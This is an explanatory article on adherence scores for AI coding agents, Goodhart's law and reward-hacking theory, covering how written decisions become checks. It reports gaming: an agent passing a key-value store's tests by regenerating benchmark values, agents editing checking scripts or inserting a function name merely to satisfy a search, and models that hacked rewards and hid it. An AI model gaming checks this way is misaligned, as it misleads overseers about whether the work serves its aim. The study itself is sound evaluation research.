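# Scoring AI agents on following decisions: when a high adherence score does not mean the aim was served

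## What it means to score an agent on following decisions

An adherence score measures how far an AI agent has followed the decisions and rules that people wrote down for it. An evaluator turns each written decision into a test, runs the tests on the agent's work and reports the share that the work passes, often giving more weight to the decisions that matter more. Evaluators have applied the method mostly to coding agents, whose work ends up in files that a script can search, but it would work equally well for an agent that answers customers or approves refunds. The score is a proxy for whether the work achieved what the people who set the task wanted, which is harder to measure, and an agent can score well without achieving it.

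### Agents and the decisions they work under

*Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) describes an agent as a system with a large language model at its core, which reasons on the context it receives and acts on its environment through tools. For a coding agent, the tools are typically a file editor, a command line and the project's own tests. If someone asks for an export button, the agent reads the project, edits several files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. It has only its training and the information in its context to work from, so if the team decided in a meeting how exports should work, the agent can't take that decision into account unless the context includes it.

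A recorded decision is a written choice or rule that an agent has been told to follow. Some teams keep these decisions in a log, often made up of architectural decision records, which are short documents that each set out one design choice, its context and the reasons for it. *Coding agents love decision records*, a developer's blog post, reproduces the instructions its author gives agents about such a log. Under these instructions, agents treat accepted records as binding, proposed ones as context and superseded ones as history, and they stop and discuss when a task conflicts with a record in force.

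Those instructions are in a file named AGENTS.md, the other common place to record decisions. Many coding tools load this file, or a similar one such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) reports that over 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a figure from the format's own website. The files range from a few lines to many pages, with a median of 638 words in the collection studied in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). Outside software development, decisions usually go in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator puts before every conversation. For example, a rule that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval would normally go there.

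### Why teams score adherence

Ordinary software tests show whether code works, but working code can still break the rules of the project it joins. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) checked the work of agents built on four language models against the written contribution rules of twelve open-source projects. The agents solved most of the programming problems but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. One patch for Django, a web framework, passed the entire test suite although its new test used a form of assertion that Django's guide rules out for true-or-false values. A benchmark that only runs the tests would count that patch as a success, even though a maintainer who enforces the guide would send it back.

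Developers also want to know whether their instruction files have any effect. Voria and colleagues used scripts to check real agent-written commits (a commit is one saved set of changes) and found that agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. Few instructions were close to that average, since agents followed 54.4% of them every time and 37.3% never. Half of the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, so many of these perfect and zero rates come from only a few commits. A team can still use such rough figures to find the instructions that need rewriting and those that need stronger enforcement than a sentence in a file.

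### From aim to score

A chain of translations leads to the number. It starts from the aim: what the people who set the task want to bring about, whether or not they wrote it down. Someone puts part of the aim into words as a recorded decision. Someone else, or a language model, turns the decision into a check, the test that settles whether the decision counts as followed. A check may be a search for a pattern in the text, a unit test (a small program that exercises one piece of code), a longer script, or the verdict of a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether the work meets a criterion. The results of the checks then add up:

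adherence score = total weight of the checks passed ÷ total weight of the checks counted

The following example simplifies a task from the decision-compliance benchmark in *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026), and its outcomes are invented. An agent has to add a button that lets users download data from an analytics dashboard. The team wants to be able to find out, months later, who took which data out of the system. The team's decision log contains the rule "Every data export must be written to the audit log". The audit log is a permanent record of sensitive actions, and the project has a function for writing exports to it, `withAuditLog`. The check is a script that searches the code the agent changed. If the script finds a new export, it requires the name `withAuditLog` to appear as well, and if it finds no export, it reports no violation.

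**The decision omits part of the aim.** The rule in the illustration does not require the log entry to name the user, because nobody thought that needed writing down. Without the name, the team cannot tell who took the data. Tacheny and colleagues call what the team agrees on the *intent* of a change, its written form the *stated intent*, and whatever the written form leaves out the *intent gap*. The gap existed before agents, but in their account it rarely did harm when the reader of a thin ticket was a colleague who remembered earlier discussions and could ask questions. An agent can ask too, but the person prompting it often doesn't know the answer. The agent then invents or ignores whatever is missing and still returns a result that looks complete. This argument rests on experience at one company, and a controlled experiment is still only planned, so it explains how the gap could do more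 damage with agents but not how much more.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same thing the *requirement gap*, meaning the difference between what the stakeholders intend and the requirements on record. The gap can arise because a requirement was omitted, is ambiguous, conflicts with another, or was once right but has gone out of date. Outdated requirements are a problem for adherence scoring because following them is itself the failure. *Coding agents love decision records* describes an agent that carried an obsolete storage design into a new feature because a record still described it as mandatory. The agent added an extra layer of code to reconcile the new requirement with the old decision, and a check on that record would have given it full marks. The problem is common enough to have a name, *context rot*, which *Does the Agent's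 Map Match the Territory?* (2026) credits to Treude and Baltes.

**The check captures part of the decision.** Some decisions leave nothing to inspect. "Run the linter" (a linter is a program that flags suspect code) is a clear instruction, but the finished files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. Voria and colleagues started with 14,902 candidate instructions. They set aside those that were vague, those that leave no mark in files, those for which they could not generate a trustworthy script, and those that no commit in their data touched. That left 2,053, so their compliance figure describes about one candidate instruction in seven.

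Even when a check exists, it can be wrong. The same researchers inspected 94 of their accepted scripts by hand and judged that 67 did what the instruction asked. The most common fault was requiring an exact match to something the instruction gave only as an example, such as a particular file name.

Krentsel and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for cases where a test accepts work that violates the written requirement under conditions the test is supposed to cover. Better tests, or in the extreme a formal proof, can in principle close that gap, but they cannot close the *model gap*, which is the difference between the conditions assumed in the evaluation and those in the real world. For example, if the logging service in the illustration accepts every entry on the evaluator's machine but rejects very large ones in live use, the check will pass even though the biggest exports go unrecorded.

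Krentsel and colleagues describe a real case in which the requirement gap and the model gap combined. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values and returns them on request. It achieved a sixfold gain in throughput and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's values on the fly instead of storing them. The specification did not require the store to keep what users gave it (the requirement gap), and the benchmark's values, unlike real ones, were easy to predict (the model gap). More realistic test data would have exposed this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing from the specification.

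**The agent works towards the check.** The losses described so far arise even if the agent doesn't know about the evaluation. When developers train an agent on the score, pick the best-scoring of many attempts, or show the agent the tests, its work also shifts towards whatever the check accepts, which in the illustration is a piece of text twelve characters long.

### Four results on the same task

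The table shows what can happen when the script runs on different versions of the export button. The examples are hypothetical.

| Result | What the agent did | Check | Does the audit log record the exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass | Wrapped the download function in `withAuditLog` | Pass | Yes |
| False pass | Wrapped the function that counts rows for a preview, and left the download itself unlogged | Pass | No |
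| False fail | Sent the download through an older export service that already logs every job, in a file the agent had no reason to change | Fail | Yes |
| Vacuous pass | Drew the button and never connected it to a download | Pass | There are no exports to record |

An agent that builds the download without logging anything fails, as it should. But the score is calculated only from the third column, so a false pass adds as much to it as a true one. A false fail lowers the agent's score for what may be the better design, since reusing the older service keeps the logging in one place.

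Vacuous passes can inflate a score substantially. Suppose there are ten equally weighted checks, only three apply to a small change, and the agent follows one of those three. The score is 80% if the seven checks that don't apply count as passes, and 33% if they are excluded. Dang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each check return "not applicable" as well as pass or fail. Voria and colleagues, who call the phenomenon *empty compliance*, found that 62.3% of their accepted scripts returned a pass when they had nothing relevant to examine, so they filtered out commits that touched no relevant type of file before running the scripts. Any empty passes that got through the filter raise their 59.8% figure, while scripts that treated an example as the rule lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

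### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relation to national income and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog and apparently written by Goodhart himself, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation.

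The best-known version is broader and comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern cites Keith Hoskin, who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

Researchers in other fields reached similar conclusions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) that organisations routinely reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another.

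Goodhart's own wording is more useful to an evaluator because it identifies what breaks, which is a statistical regularity. Among programmers who have never heard of the check, code that contains `withAuditLog` probably does log its exports, since they have little other reason to type the name. The check relies on that regularity. Pressure to pass the check gives them another reason to type the name, and the regularity weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, only one of which requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. The 2018 account adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim a success. A company that publishes its own agent's adherence score has the same temptation.

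A false pass doesn't require deceit. The agent in the false-pass row wrapped the wrong function by mistake, which left the exports out of the log. Krentsel and colleagues define a *false acceptance* as work that the evaluator accepts although it would violate the stakeholders' intent under some real condition. They treat reward hacking, also called gaming, as a special case. A timing fault that no test happens to trigger is a false acceptance but not reward hacking. If an agent removes the safeguards against such faults to make the program faster, and the evaluator accepts the result because its workload never exposes the fault, that is reward hacking. Even this definition depends on why the process selected the flawed version, not on whether the agent wanted to mislead anyone. An evaluator who searches only for signs of cheating will therefore miss the false passes that come from honest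 mistakes.

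## Why a score stops tracking the aim under pressure

Optimisation pressure is anything that favours work with a higher score, such as training on the score or keeping the best of several attempts. Without such pressure, even rough checks can be a usable guide to the aim. How quickly they fail under pressure depends mostly on where their errors come from.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a goal but cannot observe it directly, and so keeps only the states of the world where some metric exceeds a threshold. In adherence scoring, the regulator is whoever acts on the score, the goal is work that serves the aim, and the metric is the score.

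In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. If a team runs ten agents through the same twenty checks and adopts the winner, that agent is probably good, but part of its lead comes from random scoring errors in its favour. The lead will therefore tend to shrink when the team repeats the test on new tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

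In the *extremal* variant, the metric tracked the goal over the range people observed, but selecting for high scores pushes the work outside that range. The metric may have been an oversimplification that was good enough within the range. Short functions are usually easier to read, so a check that rewards them works until an agent splits a file into hundreds of three-line fragments. Or the relationship between metric and goal may change at a boundary, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A script that searches only the first few thousand lines of a change fails in the same way on longer changes.

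In the *causal* variant, someone changes something that affects the metric but not the goal. In the export example, suppose the team adds "always include `withAuditLog` in files that touch exports" to its instruction file. The agent will include the name more often, but it may not take the care that used to go with it. The team added the instruction to improve the result, not to cheat.

The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. A vendor who knows that buyers rank agents by adherence score can tune its agent to the usual checks and neglect everything else. The regulator can also create the conflict by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story (possibly a legend) that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. An agent that learns from a reward for passing checks and then edits the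 checking script fits this pattern.

Several variants can occur in the same evaluation, but they need different remedies. Running more test tasks averages out random noise, but it doesn't fix a script that stops reading too early, which will make the same mistake on every long change.

### What selection does when errors are normal

The regressional variant has a simple mathematical form. Let V be the value of a piece of work, meaning how well it serves the aim. Let X be the error in the checks, and let the score be U = V + X. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected value of work whose score is u:

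E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in value. If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a piece of work is on average worth half its score.

Now suppose an evaluator keeps the best-scoring of 100 candidates. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The winner's expected V is half of this, about 1.77. Selecting on V directly would give an average V of 2.51. Selecting by score therefore captures about 71% of the available gain, but the winning score is on average twice the winner's V.

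The same calculation for checks of different quality gives these results:

| Variance of the error (value has variance 1) | Average score of the best of 100 | Expected value of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

When evaluators pick the candidate with the highest score, noisier checks raise the winning score but lead to a worse choice. An adherence score cannot go above 100%, so the inflation would probably appear as many candidates scoring near that limit.

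Still, more selection pressure never lowers the winner's expected true value in this model. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, and equal variances, the winning score rises to about 5.45 and the winner's expected true value to about 2.72. The gap between them widens, but the work still improves. A team that knew the size of the error could discount the score and keep selecting. Expected true value can fall only if one of the model's assumptions fails.

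### Heavy tails, and errors that depend on the work

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) keeps the sum U = V + X and the independence of V and X, but gives the error X a sufficiently heavier tail than the value V. It proves that as the threshold for acceptance rises, the expected value of accepted work returns to what it would be without selection. When enormous error is much more common than enormous value, it accounts for nearly all the top scores, which then carry almost no information about value. If the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit, expected value instead grows without bound.

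The result matters for training because developers often rely on a penalty to keep a trained model close to the original, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when the score is heavy-tailed. A model can behave as before almost all the time but, with probability c/t, produce an output with a very high score t. This adds about c to the average score however large t is, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows.

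Adherence scores have a ceiling, which rules out this exact catastrophe, but they can fail in much the same way. Suppose that in the equal-variance example, one candidate in 100 triggers a fault that gives it the top score whatever its value, perhaps because the test runner crashes and records a pass. Keeping the highest scorer of 10 candidates then gives an expected value of about 0.98, and keeping the highest of 30 gives about 1.07. With 100 candidates the expected value drops to about 0.65, and with 1,000 it is practically zero, because at least one of them will almost certainly have hit the fault. An evaluator who audits a random sample could easily dismiss a one-per-cent fault, even though it determines which candidate is kept when the pool is large enough.

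Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in actual reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answers people prefer. They scored tens of thousands of random and ordinary texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous and they could not search every possible text. A checking script with a crash like the one above may well behave differently.

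Thin-tailed errors are not enough to keep a score tracking the aim if the size of the error depends on the work. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is exact for very good and very bad work and noisy for everything in between. Value has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise, which applies only where value lies between −1 and 1, has a standard deviation of 2. Although the error is unbiased and light-tailed, accepting only work that scores above 1 gives an expected value of about 0.74, and raising the bar to 3 lowers it to about 0.34, because most of the work that clears the higher bar is mediocre work with a large positive error. (The footnote puts the eventual limit at zero, which looks like a slip, since direct calculation gives a slow climb back to 1, but expected value stays capped either way.) An evaluator therefore needs to know both how large the errors are and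 which kinds of work they affect.

### Work that the checks leave out

Even a perfectly accurate check can do damage if it covers only part of the job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 for employees who divide limited effort between several tasks. If the employer can measure only one task and pays more for it, employees shift effort to it from the others. When the unmeasured work matters enough, and the employee would do some of it unprompted, a flat wage can serve the employer better than a bonus. A coding agent also has limited steps, running time and context space. Rewarding it for passing checks can draw those resources away from unchecked work, such as error messages.

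A 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes the extreme case. The philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticises it in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In the model, the world has several features, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall. The proxy includes only some of the features. When optimisation settles on the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature is at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources for a feature the proxy includes. The proxy score would then rise, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

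Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. If the proxy counts only x, optimisation raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, so the true value is only about 4.25. In adherence scoring, x might be conformity with the written rules and y how easily a colleague can change the code later.

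Whether that is a failure depends on the starting point. A project that begins with both features at 3 (a total of 6) ends up worse off. One that begins with both at 2 (a total of 4) gains slightly, because the floor under y stops the loss before it outweighs the gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that value can fall without limit if the floors are low enough, under a technical condition called compactness. Neth objects that the floors may not be that low. The condition also excludes cases with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies clearly fail there too.

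His replacement, *Actual Balance*, is easier to check. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every feasible outcome with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If both conditions hold, full optimisation of the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are today. A team can test this by asking whether its checks ignore anything it could not accept losing entirely. The answer will often be yes, but the theorem does not establish when the decline begins, and the score may be useful for a long time before then.

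### What a completely safe proxy would require

*Actual Balance* describes when a proxy will eventually fail. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions that guarantee it never will. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two behaviors that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. If no such pair of behaviors exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

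Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan. This proxy can rank one plan above another when the owner is indifferent between them, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

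The guarantee no longer holds once behaviour can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The two-room proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often an agent does each thing, so when the two rewards weight things differently, small shifts in frequency can raise one while lowering the other. Language-model agents usually choose their output with some randomness, so this stricter condition is the relevant one for them.

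No practical adherence score will meet that standard. The definition is deliberately strict, since a single misranked pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no realistic training process would move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a test that an evaluator can run. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward achieves less true reward than a base policy did. For an adherence score, that means comparing the agent before and after optimisation on some measure of the aim itself.

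### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", value. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores.

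They measured distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 100 answers give a d of about 1.9 and 60,000 answers only about 3.2. The gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly further optimisation cuts into it. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and under the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions at 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. In their tests a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

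Independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak, so it must have had another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, as answers drifted away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest the errors depended on answer quality. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper settles the matter.

The formulas describe the models of 2022. Gao and colleagues considered those models too weak to behave adversarially and warned that the curves might not hold once models were capable of it. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models hacked rewards in coding tasks and hid it, so the warning now applies.

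Later work has extended the curves in two directions. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

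√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. More data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √log M by only about 40%.

The peak gains they measured fitted this form well, but with the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. All three studies tested single answers to prompts rather than long agent tasks, and the two that measured these gold curves used another model in place of people. An evaluator of adherence can use the general shape of the curves, a rise to a peak and possibly a fall, but not the numbers.

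### Training, selection and a visible score

Selecting among finished outputs doesn't change the agent, so it can only amplify what the agent already does. If the agent produces a certain exploit in one run in a million, the best of 100 runs has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it, however high the exploit scores. A team can apply this kind of pressure without noticing, for example by trying ten versions of its instruction file and keeping the one with the highest adherence score.

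Training changes the agent, so a rare exploit that earns reward becomes more common, and the next round of training starts from there. Gao and colleagues found that divergence from the original model grows roughly with log n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a slightly higher gold peak, so it is not worse for a given gain in score. But training can go much further than best-of-n, and the agent may carry what it learned into work that nobody scores. The same concern applies when developers train against a rubric that a model judge marks.

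An agent that sees its own score during a task can search much more efficiently than blind selection does. Suppose there are ten checks, and each attempt independently has an even chance of passing each one. Blind selection needs about 1,000 complete attempts to find one that passes all ten. An agent that sees which checks failed, and can redo the relevant parts separately, needs about 20 attempts at individual parts. Programmers routinely work this way, and their repairs often fix the underlying problem.

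A failed check shows only that the work did not satisfy the check. In the export example, the easiest repair may be to mention `withAuditLog` in a comment. An agent that can edit the checking script has an even easier option, which is to change the check. The curves above don't cover this kind of pressure, because the models in those experiments were not shown a score while answering.

An evaluator should therefore record which of these pressures was present. A 90% score from an agent that never saw the checks is much better evidence that the aim was served than the same score from an agent that ran them after every edit.

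### Developers who can guess the checks

Even when the score is withheld from the agent, its developers can still see it, and they may train for whatever they expect an evaluator to test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving anything else. The paper proves that any mechanism of this kind will, in some circumstances, produce a model that is not the best one for society.

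The proposed remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw them at random. The developer then does best by improving on every task that might come up, giving more weight to those that seem more likely. This can help even with tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might have. The loss to society is at most proportional to the distance between the developer's beliefs about which tasks will come up and the tasks' real importance. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator's knowledge is narrow, the advantage disappears.

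Repeated testing also weakens this protection. In a version where the developer starts with well-matched beliefs and sees k tasks in each of t rounds, the bound on the loss grows with kt ÷ (kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, that fraction is about 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes each score noisier. To maintain the protection, the evaluator must keep finding gaps, for example from users' reports of failures, and shift the tests towards them.

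Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator couldn't see. The loss kept growing without correction, while with correction it peaked and then declined. The simulated developer chose its model by formula, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how real companies respond. Private tests also make a score harder for outsiders to audit. The scheme needs adapting for a project's own rules, and the evaluator would publish the decisions and hide only the checks, since an agent can't follow decisions it has never seen.

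### When to stop, and whether there is an aim to track

A proxy stays useful under pressure when its errors are small, thin-tailed and unrelated to quality, when the work it leaves out does not compete with the work it measures, or when someone stops optimising in time. Neth thinks the most plausible remedy in practice is to optimise until things start to get worse, then stop and build a better proxy. That requires some way to tell, independently of the proxy, whether the aim is being served. A decline may show up late or have causes other than over-optimisation. Using several proxies at once helps, but they can all miss the same thing.

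The alternative is to measure the aim directly. Neth's rule is that this is worthwhile when finding and pursuing the true value uses up less value than maximising the proxy loses. In his two-feature example, maximising the proxy loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so direct measurement is worthwhile if it uses up less than that. A team can rarely fill in these numbers precisely, but a rough comparison may be enough to show that reading fifty changes by hand is less of a loss than shipping what the checks let through.

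All of this assumes that there is a true value that the proxy can fail to capture. Neth's paper responds to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Value Capture* (2024) describes how simplified metrics replace and distort the richer values they stand for. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but finds it unclear what, since proxies distort values by definition and are still useful when those values are too complicated to measure. He argues that optimising proxies eventually produces worse outcomes.

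That argument holds even when people agree on little about the aim. *Actual Balance* requires only that people can rank some outcomes as better or worse, even if they can't rank them all. For example, colleagues may disagree about how much readability matters compared with speed of delivery. The conclusion still follows if they all agree that unmaintainable code would be worse than what they have now, and the checks ignore maintainability.

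It does not fully answer Nguyen, who worries that the metric changes what people value. Neth's model holds the true value fixed while the proxy rises. A team that has reported adherence scores for two years may come to think of a good change as one that passes the checks. Its members would then see no decline, because they would be judging the work by the same standard. Stopping in time depends on someone who still judges the work by what it was for, such as the person who has to find out from the audit log who took the data.

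## Turning a written decision into a check

Most of the work on a good check comes before anyone writes code. The evaluator has to settle what the decision is for, what would show that the agent met it, and when it applies. This is true even of the audit-log rule, which seems easy to check because the project has a function for audit logging and a script can search for its name. Once the check exists, someone should try to get bad work past it.

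### Stating the purpose

A decision's purpose is whatever the team would lose if everyone ignored it. For the audit-log rule, that is the ability to trace who exported which data and when. This purpose doesn't require any particular function to do the recording.

Knowing the purpose of a decision also helps an evaluator judge whether a failure is fair. In one task from the benchmark by Dillon and Varanasi, an agent had to let administrators delete many items at once and log the action. The agent used a function called `createAuditEntry`, but the check required `withAuditLog`, and the project contains both. An evaluator can't tell from the names alone whether the agent should have failed. The recorded reason for the decision is that `createAuditEntry` leaves out the number of rows affected and doesn't match the format of the compliance report. An evaluator who knows this can test for the row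 count and the format, and accept any function that supplies them.

Some rules are easier to turn into checks. SymPy, a Python mathematics library, asks contributors to keep the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, and a script that counts characters can check nearly everything the rule is meant to achieve. Other rules are so specific to one project that general good practice is no guide to them. Dang and colleagues point out that Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. Of the 823 rules in their benchmark, only 12 resembled a rule in another project.

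One sentence often contains several obligations, so Dang and colleagues had a language model split each sentence into separate rules and keep the original wording, its location and any exceptions. Splitting would have helped with a decision in the benchmark by Dillon and Varanasi, which requires every API route (an address at which other programs can call the application) to verify the caller and validate the input. An agent that only validated the input received none of the three points, whereas two separate checks would have recorded what it did. A rule's scope can also depend on the headings above it. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) gives the example of "Use pytest" (a Python testing tool) under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". Without those headings, the instruction would wrongly apply to the front end as well.

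### Choosing the evidence

A rule can be clear and still leave nothing to inspect. Voria and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits that agents made in projects with such files. A language model extracted everything that looked like an instruction and labelled whether the file states it directly (explicit), whether it asks for something an agent can do (actionable), and whether someone could verify it from the files that a commit changes (observable). More instructions dropped out later, when the researchers tried to generate scripts and find commits to run them on.

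| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| At least one commit to check | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The observable count is probably too high. One of the researchers checked the labels for 84 of the files and found that only 85% of the model's observability labels were correct. Most of the errors were "observable" labels that should have been "not observable".

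Instructions about commands were the most likely to be dropped at this stage. The "build and run" category made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions but only 2.9% of the observable ones. To check whether an agent followed "run the linter", the evaluator would need a record of the agent's commands. Dang and colleagues keep such a record, and 50.3% of the violations they found arose before the agent packaged its final commit.

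The purpose sometimes offers a cheaper route. A team wants the linter run so that the code is free of the faults it flags, and the evaluator can run the linter on the finished files. If it reports nothing, the code meets the purpose, whether or not the agent ever ran the command. The evaluator needs the command record only when the act itself matters, for example when a rule requires the agent to ask a person before it touches live data. (A rule about the tone of a customer-service agent leaves no file to search either, and its evidence has to come from the conversations and the customers.)

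The losses are also uneven across types of instruction. Of the 99 security instructions that the model labelled observable, 48 received an accepted script and only 18 ever applied to a commit. Half of the instructions that Voria and colleagues finally evaluated concern implementation details such as naming, so an average score largely reflects coding conventions, and a team can learn very little about security from it.

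### Decisions that code can and cannot settle

Architectural decisions are harder to check, because the evidence may be spread across a whole system or lie outside the code. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested how well language models detect violations. They took 980 decision records from 109 open-source repositories and extracted 1,317 decisions that they treated as accepted. For each decision, a search retrieved the code snippets most similar to its text, five by default. A model then answered "compliant", "not compliant" or "code is insufficient to answer", and three other models reviewed its answer.

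The researchers checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand, and the best model agreed with them on 91.1%. The published rates work out to 27 errors, and in 20 of them the model called a decision compliant when the researchers had not. It recognised all 179 compliant decisions, but only 42 of the 61 that the researchers thought could not be settled from the code. The 91.1% may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers made their judgements while looking at its answers. The two engineers who reviewed checks for Dang and colleagues did so without seeing the model's verdicts.

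The models had little trouble with explicit choices that had a direct counterpart in the code. Together, the four models misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions. Of these, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, 26% general principles and intentions, and 17% interactions between parts of the system. These shares depend on how common each type was in the sample, so they aren't failure rates for each type.

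Su and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with infrastructure decisions largely to gaps in technical knowledge. Another possible cause is that the models never saw the evidence. The search step received only files with the extensions of common programming languages, but decisions about servers or deployment often leave traces in configuration files. An evaluator checking such decisions should supply those files, or inspect the running system, before blaming the judge. Decisions about cost, staffing or how a team works leave no reliable trace in the files or the running system, so a check on the code should return no verdict on them.

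### Deciding when the check applies

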